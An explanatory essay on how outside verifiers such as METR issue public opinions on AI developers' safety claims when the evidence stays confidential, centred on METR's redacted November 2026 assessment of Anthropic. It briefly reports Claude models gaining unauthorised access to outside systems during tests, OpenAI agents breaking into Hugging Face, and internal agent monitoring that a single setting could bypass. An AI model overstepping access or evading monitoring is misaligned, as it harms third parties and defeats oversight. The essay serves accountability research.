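# Public opinions on AI evaluations when the evidence stays confidential

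## What a verifier's opinion is and why its evidence stays hidden

An opinion on an AI evaluation is a public statement about whether the evidence supports a developer's claim about its model. A verifier, who is outside the company, examines the evidence and issues the opinion. The reader, who may be a customer, an insurer, a legislator or someone who would suffer if the claim were wrong, has to decide how much to believe. Accountants have written similar opinions on company accounts since the nineteenth century, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

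The arrangement is familiar from shopping. Suppose a company bottles a sauce to a secret recipe and prints on the label that it contains no peanuts. A shopper with an allergy cannot check this. A laboratory signs a nondisclosure agreement, reads the recipe, walks through the factory, tests some bottles and publishes one sentence saying that the label is correct. The shopper has learned something useful, and the recipe is still secret. But unless the laboratory also describes its methods, the shopper cannot tell how many bottles it tested.

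With AI, the chain starts with an evaluation, a test in which someone gives a model a set of inputs and scores its responses. The developer bases a claim on the scores. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives a typical example: "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". The verifier then checks the claim and publishes an opinion on it.

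An evaluation can be flawed before a verifier sees it. The questions may measure general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon, small changes in a prompt's wording may shift the score, and the developer may conclude more than the data allow. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls one model safer than the last, it means that the model scored better on tests that somebody built. The claim can be no sounder than those tests, so a verifier who confirms only that the developer copied its scores correctly does little to establish whether the claim is sound.

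### Checking a claim and running one's own tests

The laboratory in the example checked a label, but it could instead have bought fifty sauces and published its own figures for what was in them. Accountants call the first kind of job an attestation engagement, in which the verifier checks a measurement somebody else has made, and the second a direct engagement, in which the verifier does the measuring. XRB (2020), the New Zealand standards board, makes this distinction in its local version of IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)*, the main international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction for AI, using "confirmation" for reviewing or repeating the developer's own evaluations and "robustness" for testing the model by methods the assessor has chosen.

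METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published one of each on 5 November 2026. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an opinion on an argument that Anthropic wrote. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is METR's own inquiry into how much AI was speeding up research at the company.

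The difference matters to a reader because an opinion on a claim covers only that claim. If the label mentions only peanuts, the shopper learns nothing about almonds from a favourable opinion. The opinion also addresses how well the claim is supported, which is a narrower question than whether it is true. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The risk may well have been very low anyway, since a poorly supported conclusion can still be true.

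All this assumes that the developer has made a claim definite enough to check, and Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI risk, doubts that developers usually do. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. The objection is strong for claims about loss of control but weaker for narrower claims, such as that a developer ran a stated test on a stated model and got a stated score. Some proposals do not rely on the developer's claims alone. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as both verifying what the company says and evaluating its systems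 and practices against outside standards.

### How much assurance an opinion gives

Accountants offer two levels of assurance, and the wording of the conclusion shows which one the reader is getting. For reasonable assurance, the verifier does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states the conclusion positively, as in "In our opinion, the sauce contains no peanuts." For limited assurance, the verifier does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and states the conclusion negatively, as in "Nothing has come to our attention that makes us believe the sauce contains peanuts." These definitions have been stable for a long time, appearing in an older text of ISAE 3000 hosted by MIA (2022), the Malaysian accountants' institute, and again in ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a Kenyan guide to the new international standard for checking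 sustainability reports.

Reasonable assurance is the higher of the two levels, although its name sounds middling. It falls short of certainty only because no amount of testing can deliver certainty. The negative form needs careful reading, because a laboratory that barely looked could truthfully report that nothing had come to its attention. Its value depends on how thorough the search was, so readers need some account of the search, which confidentiality can withhold. A positive statement doesn't by itself amount to reasonable assurance either. METR's agreement that risks were low is positive in form, but its value depends on the access METR had and the work it did.

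Brundage and colleagues grade AI audits on a different scale, by how much the auditor has to take on trust from the company. At the lower of their four AI Assurance Levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at level one and judged the top two levels not yet feasible. A verifier working at level one can therefore catch many honest mistakes, but its opinion gives much weaker protection against a developer that sets out to deceive it.

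At either level of assurance, the verifier is ruling out only material errors, meaning those important enough to change what a reasonable reader would conclude or decide. To the allergic shopper, a trace of peanut is material but a bottle being two grams underweight is not. In an AI evaluation, whether an error is material can depend on where the score falls. Suppose a developer treats a score of 50% on some test as the sign of a dangerous capability. A scoring error that turned 14% into 12% would not affect the claim, but one that turned 51% into 49% would reverse it. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum advises assessors who repeat a developer's tests to concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

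Materiality also depends on the reader. An insurer setting a premium may care about a two-point difference that a legislator could ignore. The verifier has to judge what is material for readers it has mostly never met, and when the evidence is hidden, those readers cannot make that judgment themselves.

### Why readers do not see the evidence

A developer may withhold evidence from the verifier, or the verifier may see evidence that readers can't. Withholding evidence from the verifier weakens the opinion itself, while withholding it only from readers leaves the verifier's grounds intact but stops anyone else from examining them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is an example of the second case, because Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report and gave the public a version with passages removed. The reasons that follow concern evidence withheld only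 from readers, although developers can cite most of them for withholding evidence from the verifier as well.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access much like an employee's. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outside evaluators access to the material and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic presents these two reasons for confidentiality together, but they deserve different treatment from readers.

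Hazardous detail is the easier of the two reasons for secrecy to accept, because withholding it protects readers along with everyone else. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold the specifics of their threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and may withhold more to avoid helping people break a model's safeguards. A good biology evaluation focuses on the steps that experts think keep an amateur from making a weapon. Publishing it with a model's correct answers would come close to publishing a manual.

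Trade secrets protect the developer, whose interests differ from the reader's. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes people close to the negotiations between developers and evaluators. Two of them said the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary information to rivals. Another raised the harder problem that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge the risk. For example, how fast AI is accelerating a company's research matters for judging danger, but it is also valuable information for competitors. Anthropic cited this competitive value when it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November assessment. A developer may be sincere in making such a redaction, but it also has an obvious motive to define its secrets broadly,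 and the reader cannot see how broadly it defined them.

Security evidence stays confidential for a separate reason, to protect a system in operation. An account of how a developer guards its model files, or of which behaviour its monitoring misses, would help a thief. The verifier also becomes a target. In an August update on its own security, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and had systematically probed its infrastructure in May. The probing included a failed attempt to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

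Precautions against leaks also limit what a verifier's staff can say in public. In a February post, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, animal codenames for unreleased models and mock interrogations for new staff. In its policy, METR warns that even confirming a lack of access to something can reveal information by exclusion, and it tells staff to base comments on AI companies only on public information. Candid staff remarks are therefore unlikely to fill gaps in the official statement.

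Test questions need to stay secret because, once a verifier publishes them, they can end up in the next model's training data, or a developer can tune a model towards them. A good score then means little. Cotra observes that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the existing alignment benchmarks. Test questions are also the one kind of secret that a verifier may want to keep from the developer.

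These reasons do not last equally long:

| Reason for secrecy | Whom it mainly protects | Does it fade? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous detail | The public | Slowly or never for weapons knowledge; sooner for a trick that works on one model, once the developer has fixed or retired it |
| Trade secrets | The developer | Usually, as rivals discover the same methods or better ones replace them |
| Security | The developer, the verifier and anyone a stolen model could harm | For a particular flaw, after repair; for the general design of the defences, only when the design changes |
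| Test questions | The value of future tests | Yes, once the verifier stops using them |

Test questions are the clearest case for later publication, and METR says that much of its methodology and many of its tasks eventually become public. How long a trade secret needs protection is a matter of judgment, but AI moves so fast that many should lose their value within a few years. A verifier that must withhold something could often name a date or an event after which it will release it, though no such date may exist for a method of making a pathogen more dangerous.

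### What the reader has left to judge

A reader who cannot inspect the evidence behind an opinion has to judge it by who the verifier is, what process it followed and what its wording commits it to. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone could not produce well-founded trust, because the details take expert judgment to interpret. Few people could make much of a developer's raw test logs, so most readers would have to rely on someone else's judgment even if the logs were public. But open evidence still helps those readers, because rival experts can go through it, and somebody with a reason to find a mistake often will. When the evidence is hidden, the reader depends on one verifier's competence and honesty. Cotra also worries that a field that relies on opaque judgment never learns enough to write proper safety standards.

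The three things left to judge were all unsettled in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of control at companies, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the internal controls work. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so a company could keep this pledge without the public ever reading an opinion.

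Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report what they find, so each developer and verifier settles access and publication rights by contract. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) raises questions about both the state of the science and the field's independence. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Financial ties between verifiers and developers vary considerably. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts model access and free usage from the companies. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, however, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

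## METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the leading case of a public opinion based on confidential evidence. A small METR team worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published the result on 5 November, together with a review of part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, the company's account of the dangers its models pose. The worry behind both documents is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. If this happened fast enough, a company's models could change faster than outsiders could check them. Only the company holds the records that show how far the process has gone, so outside reviewers need access to them.

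METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that somebody can grade, such as making a program pass a set of tests. METR said its uncertainty was high, and according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the conclusion to most, but not all, of the people who worked on the assessment.

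### What METR saw and what it did not

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, staff use of AI and the computing power used for training. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list, which also includes measurements from pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and from reinforcement learning, when it learns from rewards for doing tasks well. Anthropic shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

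METR called this access unprecedented, and it was more than METR had expected. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company declined some. METR's team could not browse Anthropic's systems freely. It did not try out the unreleased models either, and Brinsa notes that METR never asked to. For those models, METR relied on scores that Anthropic supplied. Interviews might have revealed an honest mistake in the scores, but METR would have been much less likely to catch a deliberate deception.

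Anthropic also cancelled a planned check on how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic did so midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. Auditors call it a scope limitation when they cannot get evidence they need. This one has little effect on the estimate of how fast the models are improving, which answers a separate question, but it leaves readers with no independent assessment of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety. The timing is only modestly reassuring. METR had no finding for Anthropic to suppress, but Anthropic already knew its own figures and could have guessed what METR would find.

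METR took no payment, as usual. Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### How METR measured the pace

Readers can most closely follow the part of the estimate that comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group, designed the index to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. It could date each model by the day most Anthropic employees got access, which put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. A chart of public launches would omit a model that Anthropic was already using internally to help build the next one.

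Anthropic's scores on the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this range allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, because an index has to turn test results into amounts of progress, and a rise from 80% to 90% on a test could be a small step or a large one, depending on how hard the last questions are. When METR tried other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, progress would hardly have accelerated, since the ten points a year would have become eleven.

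Including models from other developers brought the figure down to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the change. However, Anthropic's benchmarks can miss further improvement because they are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already answer most of the questions correctly.

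The data Anthropic shared on unreleased models, which outsiders could not have found for themselves, strengthened the case that the trend had changed. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump, at the model called Mythos, and that the rate did not otherwise change. The scores of later internal models make that argument hard to defend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

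A sceptic could still doubt, from the public figures alone, that the pace has doubled. METR also based its overall judgment on evidence it could not publish, and even with that evidence it regarded any factor from 1.3 to 3 as unsurprising. The unpublished evidence mattered more for METR's conclusions about why progress had sped up and whether it would speed up further.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

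METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It judged that AI explained most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% is a subjective estimate that METR called substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

Some of what those staff told METR is public. One researcher recalled that colleagues had often skipped experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but with AI they now tested many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff said that the most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, on average. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in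 an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run to finish, and ten quick experiments may all fail. METR also found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

METR's two headline figures better support the claim that Anthropic's research is twice as fast as before than the claim that it is twice as fast as it would be without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the pace has risen only to 1.3, and about 2.1 if it has tripled. These estimates are rough because they assume that the causes add up and that the 80% stays fixed.

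Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the METR conclusion that matters most to legislators, but it is also among the hardest for them to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information, and it did both. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but generally not the evidence it had found most informative.

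METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The withheld items include intermediate measures from training, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more the company gets from the same computing power by using better methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Radar Digital also lists detailed estimates of AI's own contribution to model development among the withheld items. METR says it described every redaction important to its conclusions, either in the table or in notes in the text, but found some hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

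Sorting the evidence by the conclusion it bears on shows where readers depend on METR most:

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast as before | The AECI trend, with results under other assumptions | Intermediate measures from training; estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration | Remarks from interviews; informal staff polls | Detailed estimates of AI's contribution |
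| No obvious bottleneck stands in the way over the next year | Researchers' remarks about "signs of life" | Details of bottlenecks; forecasts for future models |

Readers have a public estimate of the pace of improvement, and METR explained the estimate's weaknesses. For AI's share, they have only anecdotes and a poll that METR itself considered weak, so anyone who accepts the 80% figure relies almost entirely on METR's word. Anyone who accepts that there are no bottlenecks does too.

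METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it, so there is little reason to think the redacted pages contain a decisive number. In one way this makes the redactions a bigger problem, because a second expert is more likely to disagree with the first when the evidence is ambiguous, and nobody outside the two organisations can examine it. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration. That may be right, but METR called this evidence more informative, and informative evidence can lower an estimate as well as raise it.

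METR wrote that the redactions leave the public relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It reported, but did not endorse, Anthropic's explanation that it was protecting confidential information that could help rival developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on dangerous capabilities, defended the redactions on social media. McCandlish conceded that they would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but argued that the details had commercial value and might teach rivals to work faster.

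This is a better argument than an appeal to trade secrets. If the danger is that AI is progressing faster than anyone can manage, a document that helps every developer speed up adds to the danger, regardless of its effect on Anthropic's profits. The argument works well for algorithmic progress, since rivals could copy the methods that worked. It works less well for an estimate of how much of the acceleration is due to AI, because rivals could learn little from a percentage alone about how to achieve it. They might learn a good deal from the calculation behind it, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic could have released the percentage without the calculation.

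### The companion review and the factor of 2

In its second publication of 5 November, the review of the August Risk Report, METR found that the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but that the early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed. These judgments are compatible because an early warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before the danger arrives.

METR had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February, and that earlier review gave readers more to evaluate. In May, METR (2026) criticized an internal survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree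 that the risk was very low. Outsiders could follow most of this reasoning without seeing confidential evidence.

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The company said that by August it had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

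METR read a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic came closer to conceding the point. According to Brinsa, where the public text read "but not yet by a factor of 2", the private text gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought it more informative to call such a result roughly two than less than two.

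Anthropic's public sentence accurately reported its best guess. But a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and would have been surprised to learn that the estimate was 1.97. Being that close to the threshold of 2 is material. Anthropic's commercial reasons for secrecy also apply poorly here, since knowing the estimate would not help a rival build a model faster. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish the comparison, although it had the right to redact it. Readers learned of the gap only because a verifier had seen both versions.

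The threshold appears to be the one that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the policy's two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, automation by AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

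These conditions compare Anthropic with its own past, while the sentence Benzinga reported compares it with a hypothetical Anthropic that has no AI to help. By the rough calculation above, METR's central figures for October would give about 2 on the first comparison and about 1.7 on the second, so the company could reach its threshold while truthfully saying that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. One problem with the first comparison is that METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 may not capture the fastest sustained rate from before AI began to help.

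Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Cotra concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That goes further than METR's review, but the review covered the models of mid-July and Cotra was writing in November. Cotra reports that, in the same week, Anthropic said in its S-1 (the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

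### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November the House of Commons committee that covers business, innovation, science and trade asked Anthropic for the complete report, in a letter from its chair, Liam Byrne. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) says the letter called on Anthropic to hand over the unredacted version by 4 December or explain each redaction.

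Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, gave one reason for all the redactions: the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. White also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and pointed to the company's public support for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

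Anthropic's agreement is some evidence for METR's conclusions, because the company has seen everything METR saw. It would be stronger evidence if the conclusions were clearly against Anthropic's interests. Rapid acceleration invites regulation, but it may also impress potential investors.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that it could still be shown privately to a parliamentary committee whose job is to scrutinise AI developers. Byrne wrote that the committee needs evidence to judge the risks to the country, and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

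The argument about confidential access is the stronger of the two. Anthropic says it fears what other developers would do with the material, and a committee that kept the report confidential would not be giving it to them. Anthropic has already shared the evidence with METR on similar terms. It could answer that every new reader adds to the risk of a leak, and that a committee of politicians would have to guard the material as carefully as an organisation that puts its new staff through mock interrogations. It might also worry that agreeing to one legislature's request would make the next harder to refuse. White's letter made neither point, but Anthropic could make both in response to Byrne's second request.

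The charge that Anthropic puts competition first is harder to assess. Anthropic says it thinks a race between developers is dangerous, which would give it a reason to keep rivals from speeding up. But the same secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, so its conduct would look the same under either motive. Congress may have other ways to investigate. Mowshowitz suggests that it should want to see the full report too, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

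## Agreeing access, redaction and publication rights before the work starts

METR thought Anthropic's redactions left the public too dependent on its judgment. But it could not restore the evidence, because it had agreed before the work began that Anthropic could remove it. A verifier has the most bargaining power before it signs anything. After weeks inside a company, it has spent staff time it would waste by leaving, and it knows secrets it has promised to keep. Early agreement helps the developer too, since its staff can speak more freely when they know what the verifier may repeat.

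Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, compare the contract to the engagement letter that a company and a security tester agree before the tester attacks the company's network. They recommend that it cover access, the handling of information, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. Their subject is the embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside a company with access much like an employee's, but a verifier who never enters the building needs most of the same terms. Both sides have something to protect in nearly all of them:

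| Term | What the developer may fairly want | What the verifier needs | What a bad term does to the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A job with clear limits | Fixed wording in a known version | The developer can stretch the opinion to cover a bolder claim |
| Access | Few leaks and little disruption | Freedom to choose what to examine | It rests on evidence that the developer picked |
| Redaction | A way to remove hazards and secrets | Limits on the grounds | Unfavourable findings can disappear along with the secrets |
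| Veto | A last defence against a dangerous leak | No veto at all | Readers see only the opinions that the developer lets through |
| Review period | Time to find secrets and errors in the draft | A date after which it may publish | It can arrive too late to matter |
| Disclosure of redactions | No hints about the missing content | Freedom to report that something is missing and whether it mattered | Readers mistake a partial account for a full one |
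| Departure | Continued secrecy and the return of files | Freedom to report that the work ended early | Abandoned work looks like work that never began |

### Fixing the claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August numbers its claims, which helps. Its third claim about misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend, is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims. In two of them it concludes that such misalignment is unlikely, and in the other two only that it is somewhat unlikely, so it needs all four to reach "very unlikely". A verifier could accept all four and still reject the main claim. The verifier therefore has to settle which of the five claims its opinion will cover, and roughly what probability "very unlikely" stands for, before either side has a reason to prefer a convenient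 answer.

The text can also change while the verifier is reviewing it. When METR reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report, it wrote an updated review to cover changes that Anthropic was expected to make. METR published both reviews and promised another if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a developer could get a favourable opinion on a cautious draft and then publish a version with bolder claims.

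If the developer plans to redact its own report, the verifier needs to see both the redacted and unredacted versions to judge whether the public one is misleading. Anthropic provided both for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

### Access and time

A developer can overlook important evidence. On 30 July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.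 A verifier who had agreed to check only the results of the July search could have honestly confirmed three incidents.

Testing a developer's systems directly can uncover faults that its documents don't mention. Charnock and colleagues recount that in March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of the AI agents it uses internally. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent's activity could escape it after a change to a single setting. Interviews can reveal other kinds of fault, such as a written procedure that nobody follows. But employees may censor themselves when an evaluator is around, so a verifier should ask to choose whom it interviews and to interview them without their managers present.

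Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators get the same access as employees doing similar work. The developer would give them anything else they request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. The verifier should also reserve the right to publish refusals.

Some refusals of access will be reasonable, because a visitor may come across trade secrets unrelated to the assessment, and a court may be able to demand documents once the developer has shared them. Supervision, limits on what evaluators can take off the premises and cooling-off periods in their contracts make leaks less likely. The parties can also agree in advance how the verifier will respond to a court order.

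The length of an audit affects how much the auditor has to take on trust. On Brundage and colleagues' scale of four AI Assurance Levels, a level-one audit lasts a fixed time, while level four, which is meant to rule out deception, requires continuous checking. At each higher level, the auditor relies less on the company's word and more on its own checks, which require wider access and more time. A level-four auditor would probably need to be able to examine any relevant system without warning, because a company that knows when and where the auditor will look can prepare.

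A visit of fixed length can easily be too short. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators still could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

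Charnock and colleagues think continuous assessment is already warranted. They point to nuclear power, where the US regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. A permanent team leaves no gaps between visits, but its members may grow too close to the developer. The paper therefore suggests that colleagues from outside the developer periodically review the team's findings. Even a permanent team would fall short of level four if the developer could still decide which systems the team saw.

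Since Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, a verifier that insists on good access may lose the work to one that doesn't. A shared minimum standard makes such undercutting harder. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers independence, access and transparency. Charnock and colleagues report that the Forum has also outlined minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments.

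Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR says it tries to avoid conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain. But full operational independence may be impossible, because every verifier depends on access that the developer could refuse to renew.

### Redaction, veto and the right to disclose them

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, which METR carried out under nondisclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and it asked people not to describe the pilots as audits.

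By spring 2026, METR had much better terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote each company a private report. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. METR told readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

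On 14 October, METR published *Our approach to working with AI companies*. In November, it cited this approach as the basis for its right to disclose Anthropic's redactions.

Six days later METR published a review under older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Read literally, that right covers METR's conclusions and the sentence telling readers about the redactions. They said they expected different terms in future.

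Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic redacted heavily in November, under newer terms that are better for readers. The most likely explanation is the difference in access. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report and called their review relatively lightweight, while the November team had seen much more that Anthropic wanted to protect. A verifier that negotiates deeper access should therefore expect more redactions, which makes the right to disclose them more valuable.

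A developer's veto over publication does damage even if it is never used, because readers can't know whether a harsher review would have reached them. If Anthropic had blocked the October review, the public might never have learned that it existed. The best argument for a veto is that a developer might need to stop a hazardous leak, but it can do that by removing the passage without suppressing the conclusion.

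Anthropic seems to have accepted this for the METR team now working in its offices. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. The distinction between evidence and findings matters here because a developer that can redact a finding can effectively veto part of the report.

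METR's terms of 14 October still let the developer redact anything non-public, which may be nearly everything the verifier went in to see. Charnock and colleagues want a narrower right to redact, and want the evaluator to keep editorial control so that nobody can remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The contract could also require the developer to give a reason for each redaction, such as security or biological hazard, and allow the verifier to publish the reasons. Anthropic gave a single reason for all of November's redactions.

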